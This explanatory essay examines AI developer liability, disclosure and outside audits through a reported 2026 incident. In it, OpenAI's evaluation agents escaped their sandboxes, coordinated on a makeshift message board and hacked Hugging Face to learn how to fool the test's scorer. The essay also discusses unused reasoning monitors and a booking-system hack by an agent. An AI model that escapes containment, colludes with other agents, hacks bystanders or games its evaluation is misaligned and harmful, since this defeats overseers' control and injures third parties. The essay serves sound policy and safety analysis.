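# Can powerful AI developers escape responsibility for the harm their systems cause? Liability, disclosure and independent oversight

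## Who answers for the harm an AI system causes?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They mostly decide for themselves when a model is ready to test or release. If they judge wrongly, other people may suffer much of the deployment harm, meaning the injury, death, loss or damage that an AI system causes in use, including use inside the company that built it. There are roughly three ways to hold a developer to account. People who are harmed can sue, the law can require the company to disclose what it knows, and outsiders can check its work. An incident in July 2026 that began inside OpenAI and ended on another company's servers soon involved all three.

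### The July 2026 incident

Hugging Face runs an online platform where companies and researchers store and share AI models and datasets. In early July, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its own models could break into computer systems. Its test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an AI agent (a model that can take many steps on a computer without a person approving each one) must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no direct internet connection. OpenAI had left off many of the safeguards it puts on its public products because it wanted to know the most the models could do. The sandboxes' one opening was Artifactory, a package manager that OpenAI hosted internally. Agents could install software through it, and it could reach the internet.

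The trouble started well before July, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On May 12 an agent in a training run left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file, and the service gradually became a message board. On May 26 an agent got onto the internet through Artifactory. An internal team noticed both kinds of activity in late May. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert that staff traced to the message board, but the people on call decided that the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents' traffic took Artifactory down. The security team closed one hole and rebuilt the service, which incidentally wiped the message board, and the cybersecurity tests resumed. OpenAI says the leaders handling the repair did not know about the board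 or understand what the messages meant, although others in the company had already seen them.

By July 8 the agents had a new message board and a new way out. On July 10 one of them found Hugging Face login credentials that users had left exposed on the internet. Over the next three days, agents used these credentials and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software to run code on 41 production machines and download four private code repositories, according to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026). The loss to customers seems to have been small. According to *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, apparently related to ExploitGym and a similar test.

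Hugging Face disclosed the breach first, on July 16. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that an autonomous AI system had broken into internal datasets and taken credentials, that the company had told law enforcement, and that it did not know which model was behind the attack. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the breach had affected its own data. On July 19 a security alert inside OpenAI flagged unusual activity, on July 20 its investigators connected that activity to Hugging Face, and on July 21 OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had carried out the attack. A week later OpenAI added that the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services.

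OpenAI says it found out from its own alert of July 19, but the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. Either way, nearly two months passed between the first sighting inside OpenAI and the public admission.

The fullest accounts came on August 26, when OpenAI published a 37-page technical report and METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study the risks of advanced AI, published 91 pages of their own. In July OpenAI had described models trying to steal the test's solutions, but METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce the right answers without solving the tasks, and had gone into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. In *OpenAI,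 independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) put the number of agents in the attack at 700 and noted that OpenAI's report leaves out the instructions its researchers had given the agents.

### Management or "a bunch of agents"

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and described what its agents did as dangerous actions "that no human directed". Nobody disputes that no human directed them, but people disagree about what that means for who is responsible.

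In a letter of August 3, fifteen state attorneys general, all Republicans, told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had "unleashed" an experimental model without reasonable controls (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They demanded that it preserve its records and stop such tests until it showed that it could run them safely. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) followed with a subpoena on August 24. In September the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the incident was the "responsibility of the OpenAI management" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*), "not a bunch of agents" (Blaze Media, 2026, *Bessent blames Sam Altman for OpenAI's rogue tech*).

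California's Democratic attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. In a statement reported in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta blamed "an internal culture at OpenAI" that puts growth ahead of safety and dismissed talk of rogue machines as science fiction. OpenAI answered that the suit singles it out for a problem "that's been identified by every major AI lab".

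OpenAI never claimed that the agents were to blame instead of its managers, and it wrote that the incident "should never have occurred". The disagreement is about whether OpenAI was careful but faced a hard problem, or made choices that a careful company would not have made. OpenAI's findings give some support to both views. It had tested the sandbox, and the agents escaped through flaws that nobody knew about. But it also had software that monitors a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, which it used on many training runs but not on these tests. OpenAI concluded that the version it uses now would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

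### From developer to bystander

In one way the July incident was simpler than most cases will be, because no one else came between the developer and the victim. OpenAI built the models, set the task and ran the computers. Usually more parties are involved. A developer trains a model, a cloud company may host it, a business (the deployer) builds it into a product, and a user gives the product a task. The person harmed may be a bystander who did none of these things.

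Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports a small case from Australia. A user wanted a place in a gym class that was already full, so he asked an AI agent for help. The agent allegedly got him one by breaking into the booking software and removing another customer. The user presumably had no hack in mind. Whoever supplied the agent gave it the means to act on websites, and whoever trained the model made it capable of the hack. Each of them can blame another. Responsibility is even harder to assign with an open model, which anyone can download and modify, because the developer may not know who is using it or for what.

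Users of a chatbot at least accept its terms of service, whatever that acceptance is worth, but bystanders, like the person who lost the place in the gym class, have agreed to nothing. Bystanders can also suffer much worse harm. The Khaleej Times article *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that British Columbia is suing OpenAI over a mass school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT. People in the school could be victims whether or not they had used ChatGPT.

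Bystanders also differ in what they can do afterwards. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, met OpenAI's executives within days and asked for $100 million of computing power for cyber defence and publication of the details, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. The owners of the four other accounts were in no position to make similar requests.

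Economists call this kind of cost an externality because it falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. A company that keeps the gains from moving fast but passes on part of the losses may move faster than it would if it paid for everything. Companies seldom pass on the whole cost. OpenAI paused some of its training after July and reported significant costs and delays, but it did not directly pay for the weekend Hugging Face spent dealing with the incident.

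### What the law calls these things

A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue for compensation. The ordinary kind is negligence, or causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence, the unused monitors would help Hugging Face's case, and the unknown software flaws would help OpenAI's. OpenAI's wording would matter too. Its technical report said that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its blog post of the same day said "should have triggered".

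Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution, so Hugging Face would have to prove only that OpenAI's agents caused its loss. American courts reserve this standard mostly for unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to extend it to AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful.

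Product liability makes a maker or seller answer for harm from a defective product. Lawyers often plead it alongside negligence, as Florida did when it sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026 over harm to ChatGPT users (Bloomberg Law, *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns*, 2026). A new European Union directive, due in December 2026, will make it easier to claim compensation for defective commercial AI software. Product rules fit the July incident badly because the prototype that did most of the damage was never for sale.

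California has taken a different approach, suing OpenAI under a state law against unfair business practices. It also wants the court to treat the company's testing as a public nuisance, a wrong that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) lists two OpenAI entities as defendants and no executives. No court has yet ruled on the claims. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and it says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted each of those as one violation, each defendant would owe roughly $200,000, though a court might count differently.

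Criminal law has so far played no part. Schneier, a security technologist, asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law. He compares the intrusion into Hugging Face to the Morris worm, a self-spreading program that a graduate student released on the early internet in 1988. One answer, in Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker*, is that the act requires intent, and no human at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face. The student released the worm on purpose. *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, says the same acts would probably break the law if a person had done them, but that the law may not cover someone who recklessly releases a system capable of them.

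Lawsuits and fines work ex post, after the harm. Rules, permits and inspections work ex ante, before it. Lawsuits can also influence a company before any harm occurs, because a company that expects to lose one has a reason to take care. Disclosure means giving information to the public or a regulator. It can come before the harm, as a safety plan, or after it, as an incident report, which notifies a government or the public that an AI system has caused or nearly caused serious harm. An audit is a check by an outsider against set criteria. The work METR and Redwood did in August was closer to an accident investigation.

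Federal law can override state law, which is called preemption. Florida, Alabama and California all brought their cases or issued their subpoenas as states. A federal statute that overrode the laws they rely on could end much of that activity at once.

### Where responsibility can slip

A company may not answer for a harm even when everyone agrees that it should, sometimes because the victim cannot trace the harm to its source. On July 16, Hugging Face had records of more than 17,000 actions by its attacker but still could not name the model. OpenAI supplied the name. Proving fault can be easier than tracing a harm. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, points out that when a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without examining the software.

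A company may also be unable to pay. Hugging Face recovered quickly, but the same agents in a hospital's systems could have caused losses too large for any company to pay. In other cases, a law may bar the suit through preemption or a liability shield, which removes or limits the right to sue. Bessent has said the administration will not give AI companies such a shield.

Evidence of what an AI system did can stay inside the company that built it. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state alleges OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has dealt with the attorney general constructively. Reporting duties may not close this gap, because Europe's rules may not cover the internal model that did most of the work in the breach, according to The Next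 Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

An outside investigator may also depend on the company it is investigating. METR and Redwood wrote a long and often unflattering report, and METR thanked OpenAI for providing about 1,300 agent transcripts with the models' raw reasoning. But OpenAI had requested the investigation and limited it to the period from July 7 to July 13, which excluded the sightings in May and the alert of June 27.

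## Do the leaders of AI companies give the downside too little weight?

OpenAI's staff saw warning signs in May and June of 2026 and continued testing. The leaders of frontier developers face a similar choice with each release, because nobody can be sure beforehand what a new model will do. If a company releases a model that most of the public, knowing what the company knows, would have held back, its leader may tolerate more risk than the public does, think harm is less likely, or expect to bear only a small share of the loss.

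Outsiders can easily confuse these reasons because each leads to the same release, but a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

### One release, valued four ways

In the standard theory of rational choice, a person evaluates a gamble by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. In *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, the philosopher Lara Buchak (2017) adds a third factor, the person's risk attitude, which is how much weight they give to the worse outcomes, apart from how likely or how bad those outcomes are.

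The calculation, risk-weighted expected utility, starts from the worst outcome and adds the improvement that a better outcome would bring, multiplied by a weight. In the standard theory the weight is the probability of the better outcome, p. In Buchak's it is a function of that probability, r(p). As M-Phi's *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) explains, the function can take many shapes, provided it rises without jumps from 0 for an impossible outcome to 1 for a certain one. For a gamble with two outcomes:

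value = worse outcome + r(p) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

If r(p) equals p, the person is risk-neutral and the formula gives the standard answer. A cautious person might square the probability instead, so a 90% chance of a good result counts as only 81%.

Suppose releasing a model has a 90% chance of a gain of 100 and a 10% chance of a loss of 500, in arbitrary units, while holding it back is worth zero.

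| Who is judging | Chance of harm they believe in | Loss they count | Value of releasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral judge | 10% | 500 | −500 + 0.9 × 600 = +40 |
| Cautious judge | 10% | 500 | −500 + 0.81 × 600 = −14 |
| Cautious leader who bears a tenth of the loss | 10% | 50 | −50 + 0.81 × 150 = +71.5 |
| Cautious leader with rosy beliefs | 2% | 500 | −500 + 0.9604 × 600 ≈ +76 |

Only the cautious judge holds the model back. The leader at +71.5 is just as cautious and has the right odds, but expects other people to bear 450 of the 500 lost in the bad outcome. Liability is the obvious remedy, and it does not have to make the leader bear the whole loss. In this example, the leader holds the model back once their own loss in the bad outcome passes about 426.

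Liability does little to deter a leader who believes the chance of harm is 2%. That leader already counts the full harm of 500 and would still release the system unless liability reached about 2,400, nearly five times the harm. Evidence works better, because the leader would cancel the release if a test or an outside evaluator convinced them that the chance of harm was above 9%.

Neither remedy would change the decision of a risk-neutral leader who has the right odds, counts the whole loss and still expects a net gain of 40. A court could add punitive damages, which go beyond compensation to punish and deter, but they would stop this leader only if they brought the total above 900. Otherwise someone more cautious would need the power to refuse the release.

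### Power, confidence and pay

Psychologists have some evidence that power makes people take more risks, partly by making them more optimistic. *Power, Optimism, and Risk-Taking* (Cameron Anderson and Adam Galinsky, 2006) reported five studies. In two of them, people who generally felt powerful, or had been prompted to, were more optimistic about risks. In another, people who felt powerful were more willing to have unprotected sex. In a face-to-face negotiation, people with a stronger sense of power were more likely to risk revealing what they wanted. Optimism about the risks, rather than confidence in their own abilities, accounted for the effect. The effect was weaker when powerful people felt responsible.

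The participants were students, but a press release on Newswise extended the findings to heads of state and chief executives. *The effect of state and trait power on financial risk-taking* (Sekścińska, Rudzinska-Wojciechowska and Jaworska, 2022) reports three further studies, in which 983 people from a Polish online panel made investment and gambling choices for rewards. In the second study, people prompted to feel powerful were more optimistic and took bigger financial risks than a control group or people prompted to feel powerless. They did not see the risks as smaller, though, which counts against part of Anderson and Galinsky's explanation.

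Related findings have replicated less well. FORRT's *Power Posing* lists three attempts to replicate the claim that an expansive posture makes people feel powerful and take risks. Two failed and one had mixed results. An earlier experiment reported that people primed to feel powerful became much better at golf and darts, but *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)* suggests that power has little or no effect on such skills. Many experiments compare powerful people only with powerless ones, and *Psychological science's preoccupation with the powerful* (Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues, 2016) points out that researchers then tend to attribute the whole difference to power.

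It is also hard to tell whether power changes people or whether a certain kind of person seeks it. *Interpersonal Power*, a review of the field, raises this problem about studies outside the laboratory, and adds that participants in many experiments may have behaved as they thought the researchers expected. Ithurburn, Moore and Pedersen (2025), in *Power Motivations and Risk Preferences*, found that people who want dominance over others take more risks and expect more benefit from them. AI founders chose to start risky companies, and those whose companies failed are not running frontier developers today. So the studies give some reason to expect the leaders of these companies to be optimistic, but no good estimate of how optimistic.

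The best-known evidence on chief executives comes from the economists Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate. They studied several hundred large American companies from 1980 to 1994 and identified the executives who kept their stock options long after a prudent person would have cashed them in. An executive's salary and reputation already depend on the company, so keeping the options suggests an unusually high opinion of its prospects. In a 2008 paper, they found that the odds of a company making an acquisition were 65% higher under these executives, and that investors reacted worse to the deals. David Hirshleifer, Angie Low and Siew Hong Teoh later found that companies run by overconfident executives had more volatile share prices but also produced more patents.

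The method does not transfer easily to AI founders. OpenAI and Anthropic have been private for most of their existence, and founders who cannot easily sell their shares reveal little by keeping them. A bad acquisition also mostly hurts the company's own shareholders, who can complain or sell, while a bad model release may hurt people with no connection to the company. Still, the finding about patents seems relevant, because the confidence that makes someone good at building a new technology may also make them a poor judge of when to stop.

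How executives are paid affects how much of a loss they bear. An option to buy shares at $100 is worth $50 if the price rises to $150 and nothing if it falls to $90 or $10, so its holder gains from a large success but loses no more from a disaster than from a disappointment. Gerard Sanders and Donald Hambrick found in 2007 that chief executives paid heavily in options made larger investments and got more extreme results, with more big losses than big gains. A founder who owns shares outright bears more of a loss, because the shares keep losing value as the company does. But shares cannot fall below zero, and bankruptcy limits the company's own losses to well below the worst harm its models could do.

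People also differ in how readily they gamble with other people's money. According to a summary published by Bocconi University, researchers ran 13 studies with more than 2,600 observations. Finance professionals who described themselves as dominant were more likely to risk clients' capital to increase their own commissions, and neither greed nor a taste for risk explained the link. When the researchers held dominant people accountable for how they made a decision as well as for its result, they shifted less risk onto others. That fits Anderson and Galinsky's finding about responsibility, and it is modestly encouraging for anyone who wants to regulate AI founders.

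### Why a cautious leader may still rush

A leader with rivals may take risks that the same leader would refuse without them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

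Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Consider n teams that do not know how capable anyone is, themselves included. If one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

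s × e / μ = 1 / n, which gives s = μ / (e × n)

"Racing to the Precipice" models AI development as a race in which teams can get ahead by skimping on safety. In one version, no team knows its own or its rivals' capability, capability and skimping matter equally to who wins (μ = 1), and each team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster (full enmity). With two teams, the race then ends in disaster half the time. With five teams, it does so 80% of the time. If there are two teams with only half as much enmity, they take every precaution.

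The teams in the model cut safety because they fear a rival's success. They aren't reckless, they judge the odds correctly, and they would all lose everything in a disaster. Real companies have reasons to feel something similar. Some are commercial, and the parents in *Raine v. OpenAI* allege that the company rushed out a ChatGPT model to beat a competitor. Others are closer to that of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building AI may leave it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". Someone who believes this strongly has a high e in the model.

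Disclosure can also increase the risk of disaster in the model. When two fully hostile teams (μ = 1) know each other's capabilities, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because a team that sees a rival close behind cuts corners to stay ahead. But each team in the model chooses its safety level only once. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh get a different result by letting companies watch each other and respond.

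Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) imagines two companies that can speed up or pause at any time. Once the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. If the risk is low, they race. If it is high, the only stable outcome is for them to pace themselves. In between, either outcome can be stable, so what happens depends on what each company expects of the other. Companies would find it easier to slow down if they also counted the harm to society, which is an argument for liability. Slowing down is harder when each can hide its newest models for a while, because a company that cheats can build up a lead before the other notices. This is an argument for disclosure, at least of internal models.

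An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), also considers how much the companies trust each other. If each thinks the other is probably the sort that never stops, both race until the disaster happens. At middling levels of trust, more openness can make things worse, because if companies can detect somewhat faster that the other has stopped, each prefers to wait for the other to stop first.

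The companies in these models are much simpler than real ones. The closest thing to a test is the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026). Pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more but increased the risk of a setback if they won or tied. The researchers set the maximum risk at 10%, 60% or 90%.

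The researchers expected that people would choose more safely when the risk was higher and that each person's measured risk attitude would predict their choices, but neither prediction held up. In a later analysis of 338 participants, the best predictor was the opponent's last move. An unsafe move raised the odds of an unsafe reply by 80 to 90%. The evidence for the effect in the title is weaker, since being behind was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis but not in another. The researchers also found these patterns after their planned tests had failed, so somebody should try to replicate them. The experiment left out harm to bystanders, because the risk fell only on the players. Still, it suggests that replacing a bold chief executive with a cautious one might change less than people hope.

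When there are several developers, the average leader's caution may not matter much. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies the "unilateralist's curse", in which any one of many actors can take a dangerous step, so the least cautious decides for everyone. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether racing makes sense even for the racer, arguing that it makes rivals more likely to race too and that its benefits may be smaller than they look.

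### What the leaders say

AI leaders generally acknowledge the downside in public. Amodei said in 2025 that there was a 1 in 4 chance of AI's future going "really, really badly", and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, told Fox News in 2023 that AI could lead to "civilization destruction", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). In January 2026, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both said they would prefer a pause if every competitor paused, though Amodei added that an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

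On September 12, Amodei's essay called for slower progress in AI capabilities. A few days earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO On Slowing Down AI* (2026). In 2023 Amodei had thought a slowdown made little sense, because researchers could learn little about controlling strong models from the weak ones available then. He changed his mind because AI was speeding up the development of its own successors and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

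Anthropic's CEO proposed a three-step plan to slow AI development. Developers would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do whatever others did. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that all four of the biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would take in evaluators too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right" but added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. President Trump rejected a slowdown. Later that month the company leaders signed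 a voluntary accord with him, consisting largely of measures such as internal and external safety audits.

One reading is that these leaders are cautious but trapped by competition. This fits the race models and some of what the companies have done. Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos model because of the cybersecurity threat and has begun working with embedded evaluators. In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would include mandatory audits and speed limits (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). A leader who wants to slow down but cannot do it alone should want such a law, because it would bind everybody.

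On the other reading, the leaders lose nothing by giving warnings, which may even help sell the product by making it sound powerful. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* noted in September that Anthropic and OpenAI had both filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei is sincere but not worried enough to delay going public, and that each of the proposals happens to benefit Anthropic. Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, accused the companies of wanting to slow down only if they got a waiver on liability, according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. That charge looks unfair to Amodei, whose essay asked for a narrow waiver covering "certain kinds of safety conversations", presumably because competition law restricts agreements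 between rivals. It is fairer to OpenAI, which had backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm from AI.

Whether leaders are sincere about the risk may matter less than either side thinks. If the worked example used Amodei's 1 in 4 instead of a 10% chance of harm, a risk-neutral judge who counted the whole loss would value the release at −50 and refuse it. A cautious leader who bore only 50 of the loss would still value it at about +34 and go ahead. A leader can therefore believe the risk is frightening, dislike taking risks, say so in public, and still have reason to release.

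The comparison is rough, because Amodei's figure covers the future of AI as a whole rather than any single product. Amodei also rejects the idea that AI is a gamble with fixed odds, and says that the people who build it can make the risks "very small" by making the right choices. Rosy beliefs could come back in here, since a leader may be gloomy about AI in general but hopeful about AI in his own hands. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it. Amodei says that Anthropic sets an example which other companies then copy, a "race to the top", but admits that staying ahead also speeds up the field. That trade may be worth making if careful work can shrink the risk as much as he thinks, but otherwise Anthropic is adding to the danger it warns about.

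### Whose caution should count?

A risk-neutral leader with accurate beliefs, no rivals and full liability might value a release at +40, while the people who would suffer the harm are cautious and value it at −14. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) lays out the possible answers to whether the leader would be wrong to go ahead. Perhaps the leader may act on any reasonable attitude to risk, or morality requires a particular one, or the leader must defer to the people affected.

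Buchak favours a cautious default when choosing for others. In a talk in July, Buchak (2026) compared making a risky choice for another person to dividing benefits and burdens among several people. The comparison builds on Buchak's *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, which asks what people would choose if they did not know who in society they would turn out to be. If they should give extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble, they should also give extra weight to the people who end up worse off. For an AI release, this means the victims of a bad outcome count for more than they would in a simple sum of benefits and burdens.

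People seem to choose slightly more cautiously for others than for themselves. Pavel Atanasov found this in a meta-analysis of 18 studies with 4,784 participants, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *We are more risk-averse for other people* (2021). The difference was clearer when losses were possible and vanished when only gains were possible. It also depended on whether the chooser and the other person had a reciprocal relationship, which a chief executive and a bystander do not.

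Buchak's default is hard to apply to AI for two reasons. First, the public has no single risk attitude, and philosophers have no agreed way of combining the attitudes of a large population, especially one that includes people not yet born. Second, holding a model back can also be a gamble. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Suppose delay would lead to deaths, so that holding the model back is worth −20 instead of zero. Then even the cautious judge, who values release at −14, should release it. The conclusion depends on how much harm delay would do, and much of the public's information about that comes from companies that profit from release.

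## How is liability supposed to make a developer careful, and has it worked elsewhere?

Liability gives a developer a financial reason to prevent losses that would otherwise fall on other people. That reason is stronger the more the developer expects to pay.

### What a safeguard is worth to a company

American lawyers often explain reasonable care with the Hand formula, which comes from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was ashore. The court had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board. Under Judge Learned Hand's formula, an owner who skips a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is less than the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss the accident would cause (L). Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so economists compare the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it prevents.

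Suppose a frontier developer could spend $1 million on a safeguard that halves a 1-in-1,000 risk of a $5 billion harm. The safeguard would cut the expected harm from $5 million to $2.5 million, so it is well worth buying. But a company that cares only about money will compare the $1 million with what it expects to save in damages.

| What the company pays | Expected damages without the safeguard | Expected damages with it | Saving | Does it buy the safeguard? |
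|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of the harm | $5 million | $2.5 million | $2.5 million | Yes |
| One dollar of harm in five | $1 million | $0.5 million | $0.5 million | No |
| One dollar in five, with damages multiplied by five | $5 million | $2.5 million | $2.5 million | Yes |

The company buys the safeguard only if it expects victims to recover more than 40% of their losses. They may recover much less, because some never find out what harmed them, some cannot afford to sue, and some settle for less than they lost. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that if a thief uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI played a part. In medicine, according to *Health and life insurance as an alternative to malpractice tort law*, injured patients seldom make a claim, and only a small fraction of injuries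 lead to payment. Doctors and their insurers also pay many claims that have no merit, which weakens deterrence too, because a doctor who may have to pay anyway gains less by being careful.

Multiplying damages by five makes up for the four dollars in five that victims never collect. Tripling them would also get the company to buy this safeguard, but the company would still turn down a $2 million safeguard that did the same job, even though that one would be worth having too. But a court sees only the case in front of it, so it would have to guess how many others never reached court. Punitive damages are the usual way to award extra money, but the law professor Gabriel Weil notes in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that they normally require proof of malice or recklessness, and that courts are reluctant to award many times the compensation.

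Overoptimism weakens the incentive here too, because a leader who thinks the chance of harm is 1 in 10,000 expects the safeguard to save only $250,000. Delay may weaken it further. Van der Merwe and colleagues say that claims often take years, and sometimes decades, to reach a final judgment, although the prospect of a long and expensive lawsuit can itself make a company careful.

### Who bears the harm that care does not prevent?

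The Hand formula is a test for negligence, so a court applying strict liability does not need it. If courts made no mistakes and victims recovered everything they were owed, the developer would buy the $1 million safeguard under either rule. The remaining $2.5 million of expected harm would fall on the victims under negligence and on the developer under strict liability.

The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argues against strict liability, which would make developers pay for harm even when they had been careful. His main reason is that a developer does not collect all the benefits of its models (Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*). Suppose a medical chatbot saves patients $10 million a year and earns its developer $1 million. Even a carefully built chatbot sometimes gives a plausible but wrong diagnosis, and these mistakes cost patients $2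 million. Strict liability would make the developer pay $2 million to earn $1 million, so it would withdraw a product that does five times as much good as harm. Under negligence, the developer would not have to pay for these mistakes because it had been careful, so the chatbot would stay on the market.

The rule would also affect smaller decisions. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a user who asks about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. Most people who ask have ordinary reasons, but a few may use the answer to hurt themselves. A developer that had to pay for every such case would probably train its model to refuse far too often.

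Weil answers that the government should pay for the benefits directly, with grants, tax credits or prizes. Congress already spends billions of dollars on such subsidies. Excusing developers from liability for part of the harm they cause is also a subsidy, but a poorly targeted one, since it gives the most help to those that impose the most risk. In the chatbot example, a grant of a little over $1 million would keep the product available and still leave the developer with a reason to reduce the chatbot's mistakes.

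Ramakrishnan replies that however generous a general grant was, the developer could still avoid a lawsuit by refusing to answer the question on doses. Only a subsidy for particular kinds of answer would change that, and no legislature is likely to create one. This seems right for everyday uses of released models. The argument is weaker for internal tests like the ones OpenAI ran in July, because a company gains little from refusing users' questions if the model has no outside users. The company could reduce its liability there by improving the sandbox.

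### Can it be careless to build the model at all?

Economists distinguish how carefully people do something from how much they do it, or whether they do it at all. A truck driver who takes a longer road because the view is nicer puts more pedestrians at risk, but hardly any court would call the choice negligent. If drivers were strictly liable, this driver would take the scenic road only if the view was worth the extra risk to other people. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) uses the example of an SUV that hits a pedestrian. A court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth making or whether a lighter car would have done.

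Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way. They would ask whether a company used established safety techniques, but not whether it should have built such a system when nobody knew how to make one reliably safe. Weil adds, in a July 2026 manuscript quoted by Ramakrishnan, that some failures come from behaviour that scientists cannot currently predict or prevent. In those cases, a court could not name a precaution the developer should have taken, so the victim would lose.

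Ramakrishnan thinks this misreads the law, because releasing a dangerous model can itself be careless. In 2014 Pennsylvania's highest court said that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In a 1951 English case about a cricket ball that hit a passer-by, Lord Reid said that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. People customarily accept scenic drives, but not dangerous AI. A developer that told a jury it had released a model it could not control would invite punitive damages. Ramakrishnan found no AI company that had tried this defence. The companies say instead that they took reasonable precautions.

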